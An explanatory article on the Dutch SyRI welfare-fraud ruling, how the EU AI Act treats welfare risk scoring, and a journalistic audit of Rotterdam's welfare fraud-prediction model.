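# The SyRI ruling's influence on European algorithmic accountability and the EU AI Act

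## What the SyRI court decided and how far the ruling reaches

Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI, roughly "system risk indication") was a Dutch government system that linked data from several public bodies to flag people for fraud investigation. On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), which protects private life, and so had no binding effect. *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights* (Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken, 2021) describes this as one of the first times that Article 8 had stopped an automated system used by welfare authorities. Campaigners have since cited the ruling elsewhere in Europe, including in the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, and a later lawsuit against the French family-benefits fund, CNAF, involves many of the same questions.

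Welfare agencies pay benefits to far more people than they can check. To decide whom to check, many of them compute risk scores, which rank people by the estimated chance that a check would find fraud, an error or an overpayment. This is a form of profiling, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines as automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict aspects of a person, such as reliability or economic situation. Agencies argue that scores help them send their few inspectors where they are most likely to find something. Critics answer that the calculation also uses honest people's data, and that the scores may repeatedly flag the same poor neighbourhoods.

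### How SyRI worked

The Hague District Court, in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), traced Dutch agencies' linking of files to the early 2000s. One project, begun in 2005, compared water consumption with the declared living situation of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. After the data protection authority criticised it, investigators moved the linking into an environment they called the "black box". Parliament gave SyRI a statutory basis in 2014, and the authorities launched five projects under it.

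A project began when two or more public bodies formed an alliance. Municipalities, the tax administration, the immigration service, the labour inspectorate and the agencies that pay unemployment benefits and state pensions could take part. The alliance asked the Minister of Social Affairs and Employment to run SyRI for a stated purpose, and had to specify the data, the indicators and the risk model. A steering group advised the minister, with representatives from much the same agencies plus the police and the public prosecutor. The minister announced the start of the project in the Government Gazette. The rules allowed 17 categories of data, including tax, housing, debts, education, civic integration and whether a person had health insurance.

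A foundation called the Inlichtingenbureau then merged the files, replaced names and citizen service numbers with codes, and ran the result against the risk model. According to the State's limited account to the court, each indicator carried points, with more for less probable circumstances, and a total below a preset cut-off produced no hit. The foundation decoded the hits and sent them to analysts at the labour inspectorate, who removed false positives and decided which cases merited investigation. The minister issued a risk report for those cases.

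A risk report went to the bodies in the alliance and, on request, to the police and prosecutors. It could stay in a register for two years. An agency could not impose a sanction based on the report alone, so it still had to investigate before acting against anyone. If the analysts cleared someone the model had flagged, the rules required that person's data to be destroyed within four weeks.

The State kept SyRI's model, indicators and thresholds secret from the public and the judges, along with the data used in each project. Parliamentary papers gave only a few examples, such as a person with several lock-up garages who registers multiple vehicles in a short period. No law required anyone to tell people that their data had gone through SyRI or that a risk report about them existed. They could see the register only if they asked.

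### The two sides in court

Four organisations brought the case: the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists (NJCM), the Civil Rights Protection Platform, Privacy First, and an association that defends the privacy of psychotherapists' clients. The trade union federation FNV joined them, as did a national council of benefit clients and two authors, whom Privacy First's *SyRI algorithm system banned after court ruling* names as Tommy Wieringa and Maxim Februari. The court declared the claims of the council and the two authors inadmissible. The council had no legal personality, and the authors had not shown any concrete link between their own lives and data in SyRI, which was hard to do because the system notified nobody. The case could still proceed under Dutch rules on collective action, but in a country with narrower rules it might never have reached the merits.

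The State estimated social security fraud at €153 million and welfare fraud at between €500 million and €1 billion, figures that the claimants did not contest. It argued that fraud undermines the solidarity on which a publicly funded system rests. It said that SyRI used "a simple decision tree" to compare facts that agencies already held and look for discrepancies, and made no predictions about anyone. It also argued that coded identities, human review, retention limits and duties of confidentiality kept the intrusion small, and that the indicators had to be secret because people would otherwise adjust their behaviour to avoid them.

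### How the legislation failed the Article 8 test

Article 8 permits a government to interfere with private life only if the interference has a basis in law, serves one of the aims the article lists, and is "necessary in a democratic society". To be necessary, it must answer a pressing social need and strike a fair balance between the aim and the intrusion. The claimants relied on a treaty because Dutch courts may not review statutes against the Dutch constitution, as Appelman and colleagues explain, but can apply human rights treaties directly.

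Both sides accepted that SyRI interfered with private life. The Hague District Court agreed almost entirely with the State about the system's aim. It held that combating fraud serves the country's economic well-being, that the sums involved established a pressing need, and that the government should use new technology for this purpose. The claimants objected that SyRI had produced no results. The judges replied that the case law of the European Court of Human Rights does not require a State to prove beforehand that an instrument works.

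The Hague court did not decide whether the legislation was clear and accessible enough to count as a proper basis in law. In leaving this open, it followed *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom*, a 2008 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights on police retention of fingerprints and DNA. It also took from that judgment the idea that a State bears a "special responsibility" for striking the right balance when it applies new technology. The European Court had written this about states that claim a pioneering role. The Netherlands claimed no such role, but the Hague court held that the responsibility still applied.

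The legislation failed the fair balance test, chiefly because of the secrecy surrounding SyRI. The judges could not verify the State's claim that SyRI was a simple decision tree, because the State had not given them the information to do so. They were willing to assume that nobody was using deep learning at the time, but the statute they were judging allowed it. They also could not see how the inspectorate had validated the model. People who were the subject of a risk report would therefore struggle to contest it, and others whose data was processed could not know whether this had been done correctly.

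Secrecy was also decisive on the question of bias. The State confirmed at the hearing that it had run SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The claimants argued that closer scrutiny of such places turns up more irregularities there, which then confirms their reputation. The court did not consider this targeting unlawful in itself, but it saw a risk that SyRI would make connections based on bias, for instance about low socio-economic status or an immigration background. Because the model was secret, the court could not establish that the safeguards neutralised that risk. Human review did not resolve this, because the analysts' criteria were also secret.

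The court also considered the amount of data, reading Article 8 in the light of the GDPR's general principles, including data minimisation (process only what the purpose requires) and purpose limitation (do not reuse data for incompatible ends). The list of 17 data categories was formally exhaustive, but the judges found it hard to think of personal data that it left out. Each agency assessed whether its own files were necessary, but nobody independent reviewed the combination before a project started. The steering group's advice was not binding, and its members had an interest in catching fraud. The State also could not explain why it had not made a data protection impact assessment for each project, even though there had been only five projects.

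The court wanted either insight into the indicators and the model or "further legal safeguards to compensate for this lack of insight", so the ruling does not create a duty to publish the model. A government could reasonably conclude that it may keep a model from the public as long as an independent body examines it, though the court did not say which safeguards would be enough.

### What the judges left open

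The Hague District Court set aside Section 65 of the act that governed SyRI and the chapter of the decree that implemented it. It left in place Section 64, which gives agencies a general power to exchange data to combat fraud. It also said that using risk profiles in supervision does not in itself violate Article 8, and it distinguished earlier Dutch judgments that had accepted file linkage where the data were limited and objective criteria supported the profile. The ruling therefore did not decide whether welfare scoring in general is lawful. The court declined to order disclosure of the models from two projects, reasoning that the claimants could seek them before the administrative courts.

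The court did not rule on Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing where they have legal or similarly significant effects. The claimants said that a risk report was such a decision. The court agreed that a risk report significantly affects a person's private life, even if no investigation follows. It declared the questions of whether the decision was solely automated and whether an exception applied irrelevant to Article 8. Appelman and colleagues note that the GDPR's recitals allow for profiling against fraud where national law authorises it. A University of Antwerp commentary on a Slovak tax case argues that the word "solely" makes Article 22 meaningless in this field, because so many officials handle a file between the score and the audit. The Court of Justice of the European Union later addressed a related question in its SCHUFA judgment on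 credit scores.

The judges found a risk of discrimination that they could not assess, but they did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone. By contrast, the Overijssel district court found indirect discrimination in the risk profiling of students by DUO, the Dutch student-finance agency, in a judgment listed in the Council of Europe's *Table of domestic caselaw* (2025). Indirect discrimination means that an apparently neutral rule puts particular groups at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. The court also refused to admit the evidence that the checks had produced.

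The 2020 judgment does not concern the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, with which SyRI is often confused. SyRI was a system under the social affairs ministry, while the scandal involved a separate risk model that the tax authority applied to childcare-benefit claims. According to the Council of Europe, the data protection authority found the tax authority's use of nationality as an indicator discriminatory.

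### Why the State did not appeal

State secretary Tamara van Ark told parliament on 23 April 2020 that the State accepted the judgment (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid*, 2020). She wrote that an instrument must be effective as well as lawful, and that SyRI had not proved its effectiveness. No projects were running and no new requests had come in for some time. SyRI's results therefore mattered to the government, although the judges had rejected the claimants' argument about them as a matter of law.

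The record supports her account. Two months earlier, in a parliamentary exchange published as *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, Buitenweg and Van Ark (2020) discussed a project in Capelle aan den IJssel. As far as the state secretary could trace, SyRI's risk reports there had led to no investigations. According to a draft of the project report, the risk reports mostly contained information that was out of date or that officials already had. Van Ark had earlier blamed wrongly completed data fields. Privacy First's *SyRI risk profiling* adds that Rotterdam and other municipalities dropped SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit. Privacy First was a claimant in that lawsuit, however, and the municipalities may have stopped because SyRI was not producing results.

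Van Ark read the judgment as approving the aim but criticising the safeguards. Risk-based supervision would continue, and she wanted to explore a new instrument. Around the same time, the government proposed a much wider bill on data sharing between agencies, the WGS (its Dutch initials), which opponents called "Super SyRI". The coalition behind the lawsuit immediately cited the ruling. Platform Burgerrechten's letter to the cabinet about the bill, *Behandeling wetsvoorstel Wet Gegevensverwerking Samenwerkingsverbanden* (2020), opens with the judgment and the decision not to appeal. The version before the Dutch Senate in 2021 was aimed at financial and organised crime but would let ministers extend it to welfare by decree. Appelman and colleagues doubted that a framework law that left so many details to decrees took the "special responsibility" seriously enough.

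### In what sense the ruling is a precedent

Philip Alston, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, had intervened in support of the claimants. In October 2019 he warned that the Netherlands was building a "surveillance state for the poor". He called the judgment a "strong legal precedent", and Privacy International and Human Rights Watch also welcomed it.

The SyRI ruling is a first-instance judgment, and its declaration covers the four successful organisations and the people whose interests they represent. No court abroad has to follow it. The European Court of Human Rights has authority over the meaning of Article 8, but Appelman and colleagues observed that by 2021 it had not yet considered an automated decision system run by a public authority. The Dutch government did not appeal, so the ruling became final, but no higher Dutch court ever endorsed its reasoning.

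The ruling's reasoning can still persuade courts that it does not bind, and Article 8 of the ECHR applies in every member state of the Council of Europe. But Appelman and colleagues find that the court did not sufficiently justify using GDPR principles to interpret Article 8. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights treats the ECHR as a minimum for EU law, but this does not mean that EU law sets the standard for the ECHR. The court could have applied the GDPR directly alongside Article 8. Appelman and colleagues suspect that it preferred the flexibility of the ECHR, which let it avoid a technical analysis and perhaps a reference to the EU's Court of Justice.

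Their other objection seems to me-too critics of SyRI the more uncomfortable one, because it concerns what the claimants won.

They argue that transparency is only a precondition for asking whether placing people under suspicion in this way is justified, a question the judges never had to answer. A government that opened its model to inspection could say that the Hague ruling did not apply to it, and a court would then have to weigh that question from scratch.

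The clearest trace of SyRI in a later foreign judgment is a faint one from Slovakia. In late 2021 the Slovak Constitutional Court ruled on eKasa, a system that sends every shop receipt to the tax authority. The authority used the data to score businesses for risk, although no statute mentioned scoring. The translated extracts in husovec.eu's *The Slovak Constitutional Court on Risk Profiling and Automated Decision-Making* show that the judges named SyRI as an example of the dangers of automated assessment without enough supervision. However, they cited a Human Rights Watch page from November 2019, three months before the Hague judgment. They knew of the controversy, but the passage does not rely on the ruling. The judges also invoked the State's "special responsibility" for new technology, as the Hague court had, but both courts took that idea from *S. and Marper*.

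Other European decisions call for the same caution. The Council of Europe, which oversees the Convention, includes SyRI in a table of national cases on AI and human rights. But the table also shows that courts were asking for explanations before the SyRI ruling. In 2017 the highest Dutch administrative court demanded openness about the data and workings of a permit algorithm, and in 2019 the Italian Council of State objected to an opaque system for assigning teachers. Some later Article 8 cases were decided on whether the interference had a sufficient basis in law, a question the Hague judges had skipped in SyRI. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in London held that police use of facial recognition in South Wales lacked such a basis, though it accepted that the use would otherwise have been proportionate. In 2021 the appeal court in The Hague found that the law did not sufficiently provide for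 preventive searches of people whom a police risk tool had singled out in Rotterdam. The table's summaries are only a few lines each, too short to show whether either court considered the SyRI judgment.

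## How the AI Act treats welfare scoring

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, fourteen months after the Hague judgment, and the EU published the final regulation in July 2024. The Act bans a short list of practices, including social scoring. It permits a longer list of "high-risk" systems if the organisations that build and use them meet certain duties. A welfare risk score can fall into either group. Neither the articles nor the recitals of the Act name SyRI, so evidence of the ruling's influence has to come from the negotiations and the Commission's later guidance.

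### How campaigners used SyRI

The 2021 draft banned public authorities from scoring people's "trustworthiness" and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to their behaviour. Human Rights Watch's *How the EU’s Flawed Artificial Intelligence Regulation Endangers the Social Safety Net*, published that year, used SyRI to show what such a ban might miss. Human Rights Watch thought the drafters had in mind a single general-purpose score that would decide whether someone could board a plane or get a loan. SyRI was narrower, but it could still do serious harm by wrongly marking someone as a fraud risk. The organisation recounted the Hague ruling, called SyRI a cautionary tale, and asked the EU to ban systems that predict fraud from records of people's past behaviour. It also wanted the ban to cover private companies.

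In October 2023, while Parliament and the Council were negotiating the final text, Human Rights Watch, the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net and EDRi, a European network of such groups, jointly sent them amendments. Human Rights Watch's *Proposed amendments to the proposal for an EU AI Act* (2023) would have explicitly named public assistance benefits in the ban. Its main example is the scoring of claimants by the French family-benefits funds, and SyRI is one of several others.

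The 2023 text describes SyRI as a "now-defunct" tool and does not mention the judgment. The three groups used SyRI more as an example of harm than as a legal authority. They held that procedural safeguards cannot fix the harm done by linking files on large numbers of people, whereas the Hague court had accepted that further safeguards might make up for a secret model. They also argued that the EU should prohibit AI social scoring in all circumstances, because a score that favours one person disadvantages another. That argument is too broad, because any way of choosing whom to inspect, including an inspector's hunch, disadvantages the people it picks.

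The legislators dropped the word "trustworthiness" from the ban on social scoring and extended the ban to private actors. Human Rights Watch had asked for that extension in 2021, though controversy over commercial credit scores is at least as plausible a cause as SyRI. The legislators kept AI systems used for public benefits on the high-risk list instead of banning them.

The draft's wording suggests that China's social credit system influenced it more than the SyRI ruling did. European politicians and journalists commonly described the Chinese system as a state score of each citizen's trustworthiness, and the draft spoke of "public authorities" and "trustworthiness". A European Parliament study on biometric recognition mentioned the system as a danger, as did the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, when it called for a stricter ban. This evidence is circumstantial,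 because the Act never names China either. The common European description was also partly wrong, since China has no national score for every citizen and its social credit system mostly tracks whether companies comply with regulations.

### What the ban on social scoring requires

Article 5(1)(c) applies only if a practice meets all of its conditions:

- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
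- The system evaluates or classifies people "over a certain period of time", using their social behaviour or their known, inferred or predicted personal or personality characteristics.
- The score leads to detrimental or unfavourable treatment, either in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or in a way that is unjustified or disproportionate to the person's behaviour.

The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025) give most of the ban's terms a broad meaning. A score can be a number, a ranking or a label. Personal characteristics include income, address, debts and household members. The data must cover a period of time, a condition that is meant to exclude a one-off rating based on data from one specific context. Treatment can be unfavourable without proof of harm, and the Commission's example is people whom an authority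 selects for extra inspections on suspicion of fraud. An agency therefore cannot escape the ban by arguing that its score only triggers a check. Human review does not exempt a system either, as long as the AI output plays "a sufficiently important role" in the decision.

Many welfare risk scores would meet the conditions up to this point. Whether a score is lawful then depends on where its data came from and what the agency does with the result.

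The European Commission gives the example of a social welfare agency that estimates the probability of fraud among people who receive household allowances. The agency is banned from doing this using characteristics with no apparent connection to fraud, such as a spouse's nationality or ethnic origin, an internet connection, behaviour on social platforms and performance at work. It may, however, use lawfully collected data that are relevant to allocating the benefit, because checking that benefits go to the right people is a legitimate aim. A footnote to the example ends with the stray words "Familiales (CNAF)", apparently left over from a reference to the French fund. The Commission also treats it as prohibited for a public authority to look for fraud in student housing grants using internet connections, family status or level of education.

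It is easy to agree that a spouse's ethnic origin is irrelevant to social assistance, but the relevance of water consumption is harder to judge. Utilities collect the figures for billing, which has nothing to do with social assistance, yet unusually low use may be good evidence that nobody lives at an address. Relevance is a matter of degree, and the Commission leaves it to be assessed case by case.

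The guidelines mention SyRI in a footnote. The accompanying passage describes a tax authority that profiles parents for child-benefit fraud using low income and dual nationality, then stops their payments and demands money back. The footnote compares this to the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal and adds that a Dutch court found SyRI unlawful in 2020. This is documented influence in an official text about this provision, but it is limited, because the European Commission cited the ruling in connection with a different system, run by a different authority, and used none of the court's reasoning.

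The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) can interpret the Act authoritatively, as *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) acknowledges.

That court will have difficulty with Recital 31, under which the ban should not affect lawful evaluations of people for a specific purpose. The Commission lists fraud detection among the practices that may qualify. Dutch legislation authorised SyRI and listed the data it could use, so the government could have called it lawful evaluation until 2020, when the Hague court found the legislation incompatible with Article 8. For a system with its own statute, the ban may therefore add little until claimants have had a court test the statute against human rights law, as the SyRI claimants did without the AI Act.

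The Act does help a regulator in one respect. If a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, examines a score, the European Commission expects the agency and the developer to show that the practice is legitimate. They would have to explain how the system works and where its data come from, which the Dutch State refused to do in 2020.

Article 5(1)(d) bans AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The Commission excludes systems that assess the risk of irregularities in an administrative investigation, even if the investigation might turn up evidence of an offence. This limits the ban's reach over welfare scoring, even though benefit fraud can be a crime. How national law classifies an offence is not conclusive, since the CJEU gives "criminal offence" a meaning of its own.

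### The high-risk route

Welfare scoring systems that are not banned will usually be high-risk. Point 5(a) of Annex III covers AI systems intended for public authorities, or others acting for them, to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Point 5(a) does not mention fraud, but it also lacks the express exemption for detecting financial fraud that point 5(b) includes for credit scoring.

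The European Commission takes the same view in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). One example of a high-risk system searches benefit applications for irregularities or signs of fraud and flags some for a case handler, who decides whether the claim is fraudulent. The Commission classes it as high-risk because the flag determines who faces further scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. Another example is a score that predicts fraud or long-term dependency among people seeking social housing or unemployment benefits.

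Both examples concern eligibility decisions, while SyRI searched for fraud among people who might already be receiving benefits. The draft seems to cover such searches too. The European Commission counts a later review, including one that finds an overpayment, as an evaluation of eligibility, and it lists "singling them out for further inspections" among the risks that justify the classification.

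The draft is dated 19 May 2026. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, notes that there is no formal timetable for adopting it. The consultation stayed open until 23 July, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, and the text was still a draft in September.

A developer can exempt a system on the Annex III list from the high-risk classification if it poses no significant risk. Under Article 6(3), the developer must show that the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a human has already completed, detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, or only prepares an assessment. A system that profiles people can never use the exemption, and risk scoring is a form of profiling, as the CJEU held for credit scores in SCHUFA. A welfare agency therefore cannot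 exempt its score by arguing that it only prepares an inspector's decision, or by adding a human reviewer.

The developer (the "provider") of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, examine the data for bias, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. In most welfare cases the provider certifies its own compliance. Human Rights Watch criticised self-certification in 2021 and objected that the draft placed few obligations on agencies that bought software instead of writing it.

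The Act as adopted in 2024 places more duties on these agencies, which it calls "deployers". Under Article 27, before first using a high-risk system, a public body must assess its effect on fundamental rights. The assessment must set out how and how often the body will use the system, which groups this may affect, what harm could follow, who will oversee the system and how people can complain. The body must send the results to the market surveillance authority. Article 49 also requires public authorities to register their use of the system in an EU database. Human Rights Watch had warned that the draft's database might show that a company sold fraud-scoring software in France but not which agencies used it.

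Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Because the right applies only to decisions, a family that an inspector visits because of a score, and then clears, may have nothing to ask about. It would have to argue that selecting it for a visit was itself a decision. SCHUFA offers some support for this argument, since the CJEU held that producing a score can be an automated decision under the GDPR when someone else relies on it heavily.

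### When the rules apply

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since 2 August 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that no authority had announced any action under the social-scoring provision.

The high-risk duties were due to follow on 2 August 2026. Days before, the European Union postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The duties for Annex III systems, including those used for public benefits, now start on 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The main practical reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, which tell developers how to comply. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards,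 on quality management.

Systems that public authorities already use have a later deadline. The amended Article 111, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, gives providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities until 2 August 2030 to comply. A significant change to a system's design ends this grace period early. An agency that makes no such change could therefore use its model for more than ten years after the SyRI ruling before the high-risk duties apply, and an agency planning a new model has a reason to launch it before December 2027. The ban has no such grace period, and the GDPR and Article 8 apply throughout.

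### Putting SyRI through the Act

If the Dutch government launched SyRI today, the AI Act would apply only if SyRI were an AI system. Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations, and the recitals exclude systems that only execute rules written by people. In 2021, Human Rights Watch read the draft definition as covering such rule-based systems too.

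SyRI would probably fall outside the AI Act altogether if officials wrote the rules of the State's "simple decision tree" by hand, and inside it if software learned them from past fraud cases. The State kept the model secret, so it is unclear which happened. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights applied either way, so the 2020 ruling is wider than the Act in this respect. This matters for welfare agencies because many of them could run fairly simple models.

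If SyRI did count as AI, whether the ban covered it would be a close question. It classified people using personal records, and a hit could lead to an investigation. The analysts' review would probably not exempt it, because they reviewed only people the model had picked out. The doubt is whether the data were relevant. The legislation allowed the use of education and civic-integration records, which resemble the irrelevant characteristics in the Commission's examples, but also income and housing records, which bear directly on many benefits. Each project chose its own data and indicators, and without knowing these, nobody can say whether the ban would cover a given project. It would probably cover one that scored people on their schooling, but not one that compared two declarations of the same address.

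When used to check benefits, SyRI would be high-risk under point 5(a), and its profiling would rule out the exemption. The State could not avoid this classification by arguing that a foundation merged the files while an inspectorate assessed the hits, because the European Commission assesses connected AI components together. SyRI also looked for tax and labour-law violations, which point 5(a) does not cover.

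The high-risk duties would meet some of the Hague court's objections. Documentation would let a regulator see the model and check how its developer tested it for bias. Article 27 would require a fundamental-rights assessment in addition to the data protection assessments that the State omitted, although an agency may reuse an earlier fundamental-rights assessment in similar cases. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, whereas the State notified nobody under SyRI.

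The public would still not see the model or its indicators. Police and prosecutors could also request SyRI's risk reports, and the Act keeps registrations of law-enforcement systems in a closed part of the database. In 2021, Human Rights Watch cited this overlap when it warned that governments might stretch secrecy rules for law enforcement to cover welfare systems.

Of SyRI's problems, the Act does least to address the lack of independent review before a project combined its files. The provider certifies the system and the agency writes the fundamental-rights assessment, so the first independent review may happen only when a regulator decides to conduct one.

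## What the Rotterdam audit found inside a welfare algorithm

Rotterdam's welfare department used its own risk score from 2017 to 2021, separately from SyRI. The city's audit office criticised the score in April 2021, and the city stopped using it later that year. In March 2023 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED published a far more detailed audit after running the model themselves. Nobody could do this with SyRI, because the State kept its model secret even from the judges.

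### How the reporters got the model

The reporters made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests across a dozen countries, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). They contacted dozens of cities, but only Rotterdam would share its code. It also gave them the list of variables, its performance evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists. Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* describes the audit that this material allowed. The audit was partial because the code shows how the city trained a model but not which patterns the model learned. The city released the trained model after months of negotiation, when it faced possible court action.

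Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each variable instead. In the file containing the charts, the reporters found the individual records behind them, which the city confirmed it had disclosed by mistake. The records contained no names, phone numbers or postcodes, and Lighthouse Reports decided to use them for the analysis and delete them after publication. Other newsrooms are unlikely to get data this way. Feathers points out in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that the public got a full picture only six years after Rotterdam deployed the system.

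### From 315 variables to an interview

The consulting firm Accenture built the first version, and the city took over development in 2018. The model scored about 30,000 welfare recipients using 315 variables. These included age, gender, marital status, district, time at the current address and about 20 measures of language. Another 54 were caseworkers' subjective assessments, for instance of someone's appearance. The model also used the length of a person's last relationship and how often they had emailed the city.

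Some of this information lost its meaning when it was converted into numbers for the model. *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a WIRED story republished by the Pulitzer Center, explains that software turned any caseworker comment into a 1 and a blank field into a 0, so praise and criticism had the same effect. About half the people in the data had a 0 for native language, and the city did not know what that meant.

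The model consisted of decision trees, which sort people through a series of yes-or-no questions. The first question might be whether someone is a woman, followed by questions about children for women and Dutch language skills for men. Each path ends in a number. Rotterdam used a "gradient boosting machine", which builds trees one after another so that each corrects errors left by the earlier ones. It had 500 trees with up to nine questions each, and the software combined their numbers into a score between 0 and 1. Because later questions depend on earlier answers, being male could raise one person's score and lower another's. The software learned these questions from past cases, so the model would almost certainly count as AI under the AI Act, while it is uncertain whether SyRI would.

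The city ranked all recipients by score and treated the top 10 percent as high-risk. It typically investigated the 1,000 to 1,500 people with the highest scores each year. It chose others at random or by theme, such as single men in a particular neighbourhood.

The city and the people it checked describe these investigations very differently. In Gemeente Rotterdam's *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (2023), the city told its council that a re-examination was a periodic conversation with an income adviser, not a fraud investigation. It said advisers followed the same procedure however a person had been selected, and mostly found mistakes that recipients benefited from correcting early. Fraud investigations, it said, began with a specific tip and used no algorithm.

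Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023) describes the case of Pepita Ceelie, whom the model selected in 2021. She had to explain a €150 birthday gift from her brother, and the city closed her case after more than five months, having found no wrongdoing. Investigators suspended the benefits of another woman, whom the model had ranked as high-risk, until she produced the right bank statements two days later. Some cases led to home visits. Even if the city was right not to call these fraud investigations, a high score could harm someone who had done nothing wrong.

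### Why the training data mattered

The city trained the model on 12,707 people it had already investigated, each labelled according to whether investigators had found a breach of the rules. The label did not distinguish deliberate fraud from an honest mistake on a form.

These people had come to the city's attention in different ways, including random checks, anonymous tips and themed investigations. Suppose most of the women in the data had come from tips, most of the men had come from random checks, and tips uncovered more violations. The model would then learn to associate women with violations even if women broke the rules no more often than men. The city declined to say in detail how it had selected the people in the data, so outsiders can't tell how much this happened.

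About half of the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with around 21 percent of those the city checked at random. The data also included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample of the same size would have included about 880. Age was still by far the most important variable, and younger people received higher scores. Young recipients may make more mistakes, but 52 cases are too few to show that.

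### Changing one characteristic at a time

Lighthouse Reports tested the model in two ways. The simple test asked whether two groups in the real data had the same chance of a high-risk score. For gender, the condition is:

P(high risk | woman) = P(high risk | man)

A difference here could come from something else, such as the women being younger. The controlled test therefore holds all other characteristics, C, constant:

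P(high risk | woman, C = c) = P(high risk | man, C = c)

The reporters made two copies of the training data, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, and scored both. They counted a score as high-risk if it exceeded the cut-off for the top tenth of scores in the original data. Because a model can behave unusually on the data used to train it, they repeated the tests on artificial records with similar statistical patterns and got mostly similar results.

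In the controlled test, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to receive a high-risk score. Language had a larger effect. The high-risk group was about 2.2 times as large when the reporters gave everyone poor Dutch as when they gave everyone good Dutch. Changing only age could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559. Parents in the real data were roughly twice as likely as non-parents to count as high-risk, but when the reporters made everyone the parent of one child, the share above the cut-off was only 1.09 times the expected share. Most of the gap for parents therefore came from characteristics that tend to accompany parenthood, such as having been in a relationship.

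The model did not use ethnicity or place of birth, but language can act as a proxy for both. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had concluded that using language to select people as high-risk is indirect discrimination on the basis of origin. The city pointed out that some people born in the Netherlands also struggle with written Dutch, so the proxy is imperfect.

The model used gender directly, without a proxy. It also used marital status, and Dutch equal-treatment law protects both. This contradicts what state secretary Raymond Knops told parliament in June 2021, when he reported that, according to the city, an internal audit had found no protected characteristics, such as nationality, among the inputs (Tweede Kamer, 2021). Anyone with the variable list could have caught this. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) argues that examining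 such categories could have identified the biases before the city deployed the model, although measuring their size required the model itself.

The reporters took the profile of a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam and changed it step by step into that of "Sara", a fictional single mother. The original profile ranked 16,815 out of 30,000, where higher numbers mean higher risk and anyone above about 27,000 might face investigation.

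| Change | Places moved | New position |
|---|---|---|
| Female instead of male | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| Has two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
| Single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| Struggles to pay bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |

Only the last change moves Sara into the high-risk group. The positions are estimates, because Lighthouse Reports simulated the ranking from the average and spread of scores that the city supplied. The effect of each change also depends on the others, because the model uses decision trees, so making the changes in a different order could give different steps. Changing gender has a large effect for this man, but across the whole dataset it moved the average score by only about 0.02.

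### How well the model worked, and what the audit could not test

Rotterdam's internal evaluation found the model 50 percent more accurate than random selection. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed its performance curve for the reporters, called it "essentially random guessing". That seems too harsh if the city's figure refers to the share of checks that find a violation. Random checks found violations in about 21 percent of cases, so checks based on the model would have found them in roughly 32 percent. A department with few inspectors could reasonably value that improvement, though about two-thirds of the people it called in would have done nothing wrong.

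The audit's main limitation is that the city withheld the outcome of each past investigation. The reporters could show that the model gave some groups higher scores, but not whether those groups broke the rules more often or whether the model made more errors about them. Even if the city had released the outcomes, past enforcement might have distorted the recorded violation rates. Some of the hypothetical people also had improbable combinations of characteristics, such as being over 60 with a young child. The audit covered only the 2020–2021 version of the model, which shared 70 percent of its variables with the first version.

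Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had produced similar results. It had changed the variables four times before giving up on the model, and now considered the language variables an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. It still defended checking people, arguing that the longer an incorrect payment continues, the worse the outcome for the recipient. Its code included a script to test for bias by gender, age, district and relationship status. The city said it had never run that script but had run similar tests.

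### What the SyRI ruling contributed

A council majority wanted to continue Rotterdam's SyRI project in 2019, but Mayor Ahmed Aboutaleb ended it because he doubted it was lawful, according to a letter from FNV and Platform Burgerrechten (2021), both of which had campaigned against SyRI. The city kept using its own model for more than a year after the Hague judgment, which concerned only the SyRI legislation.

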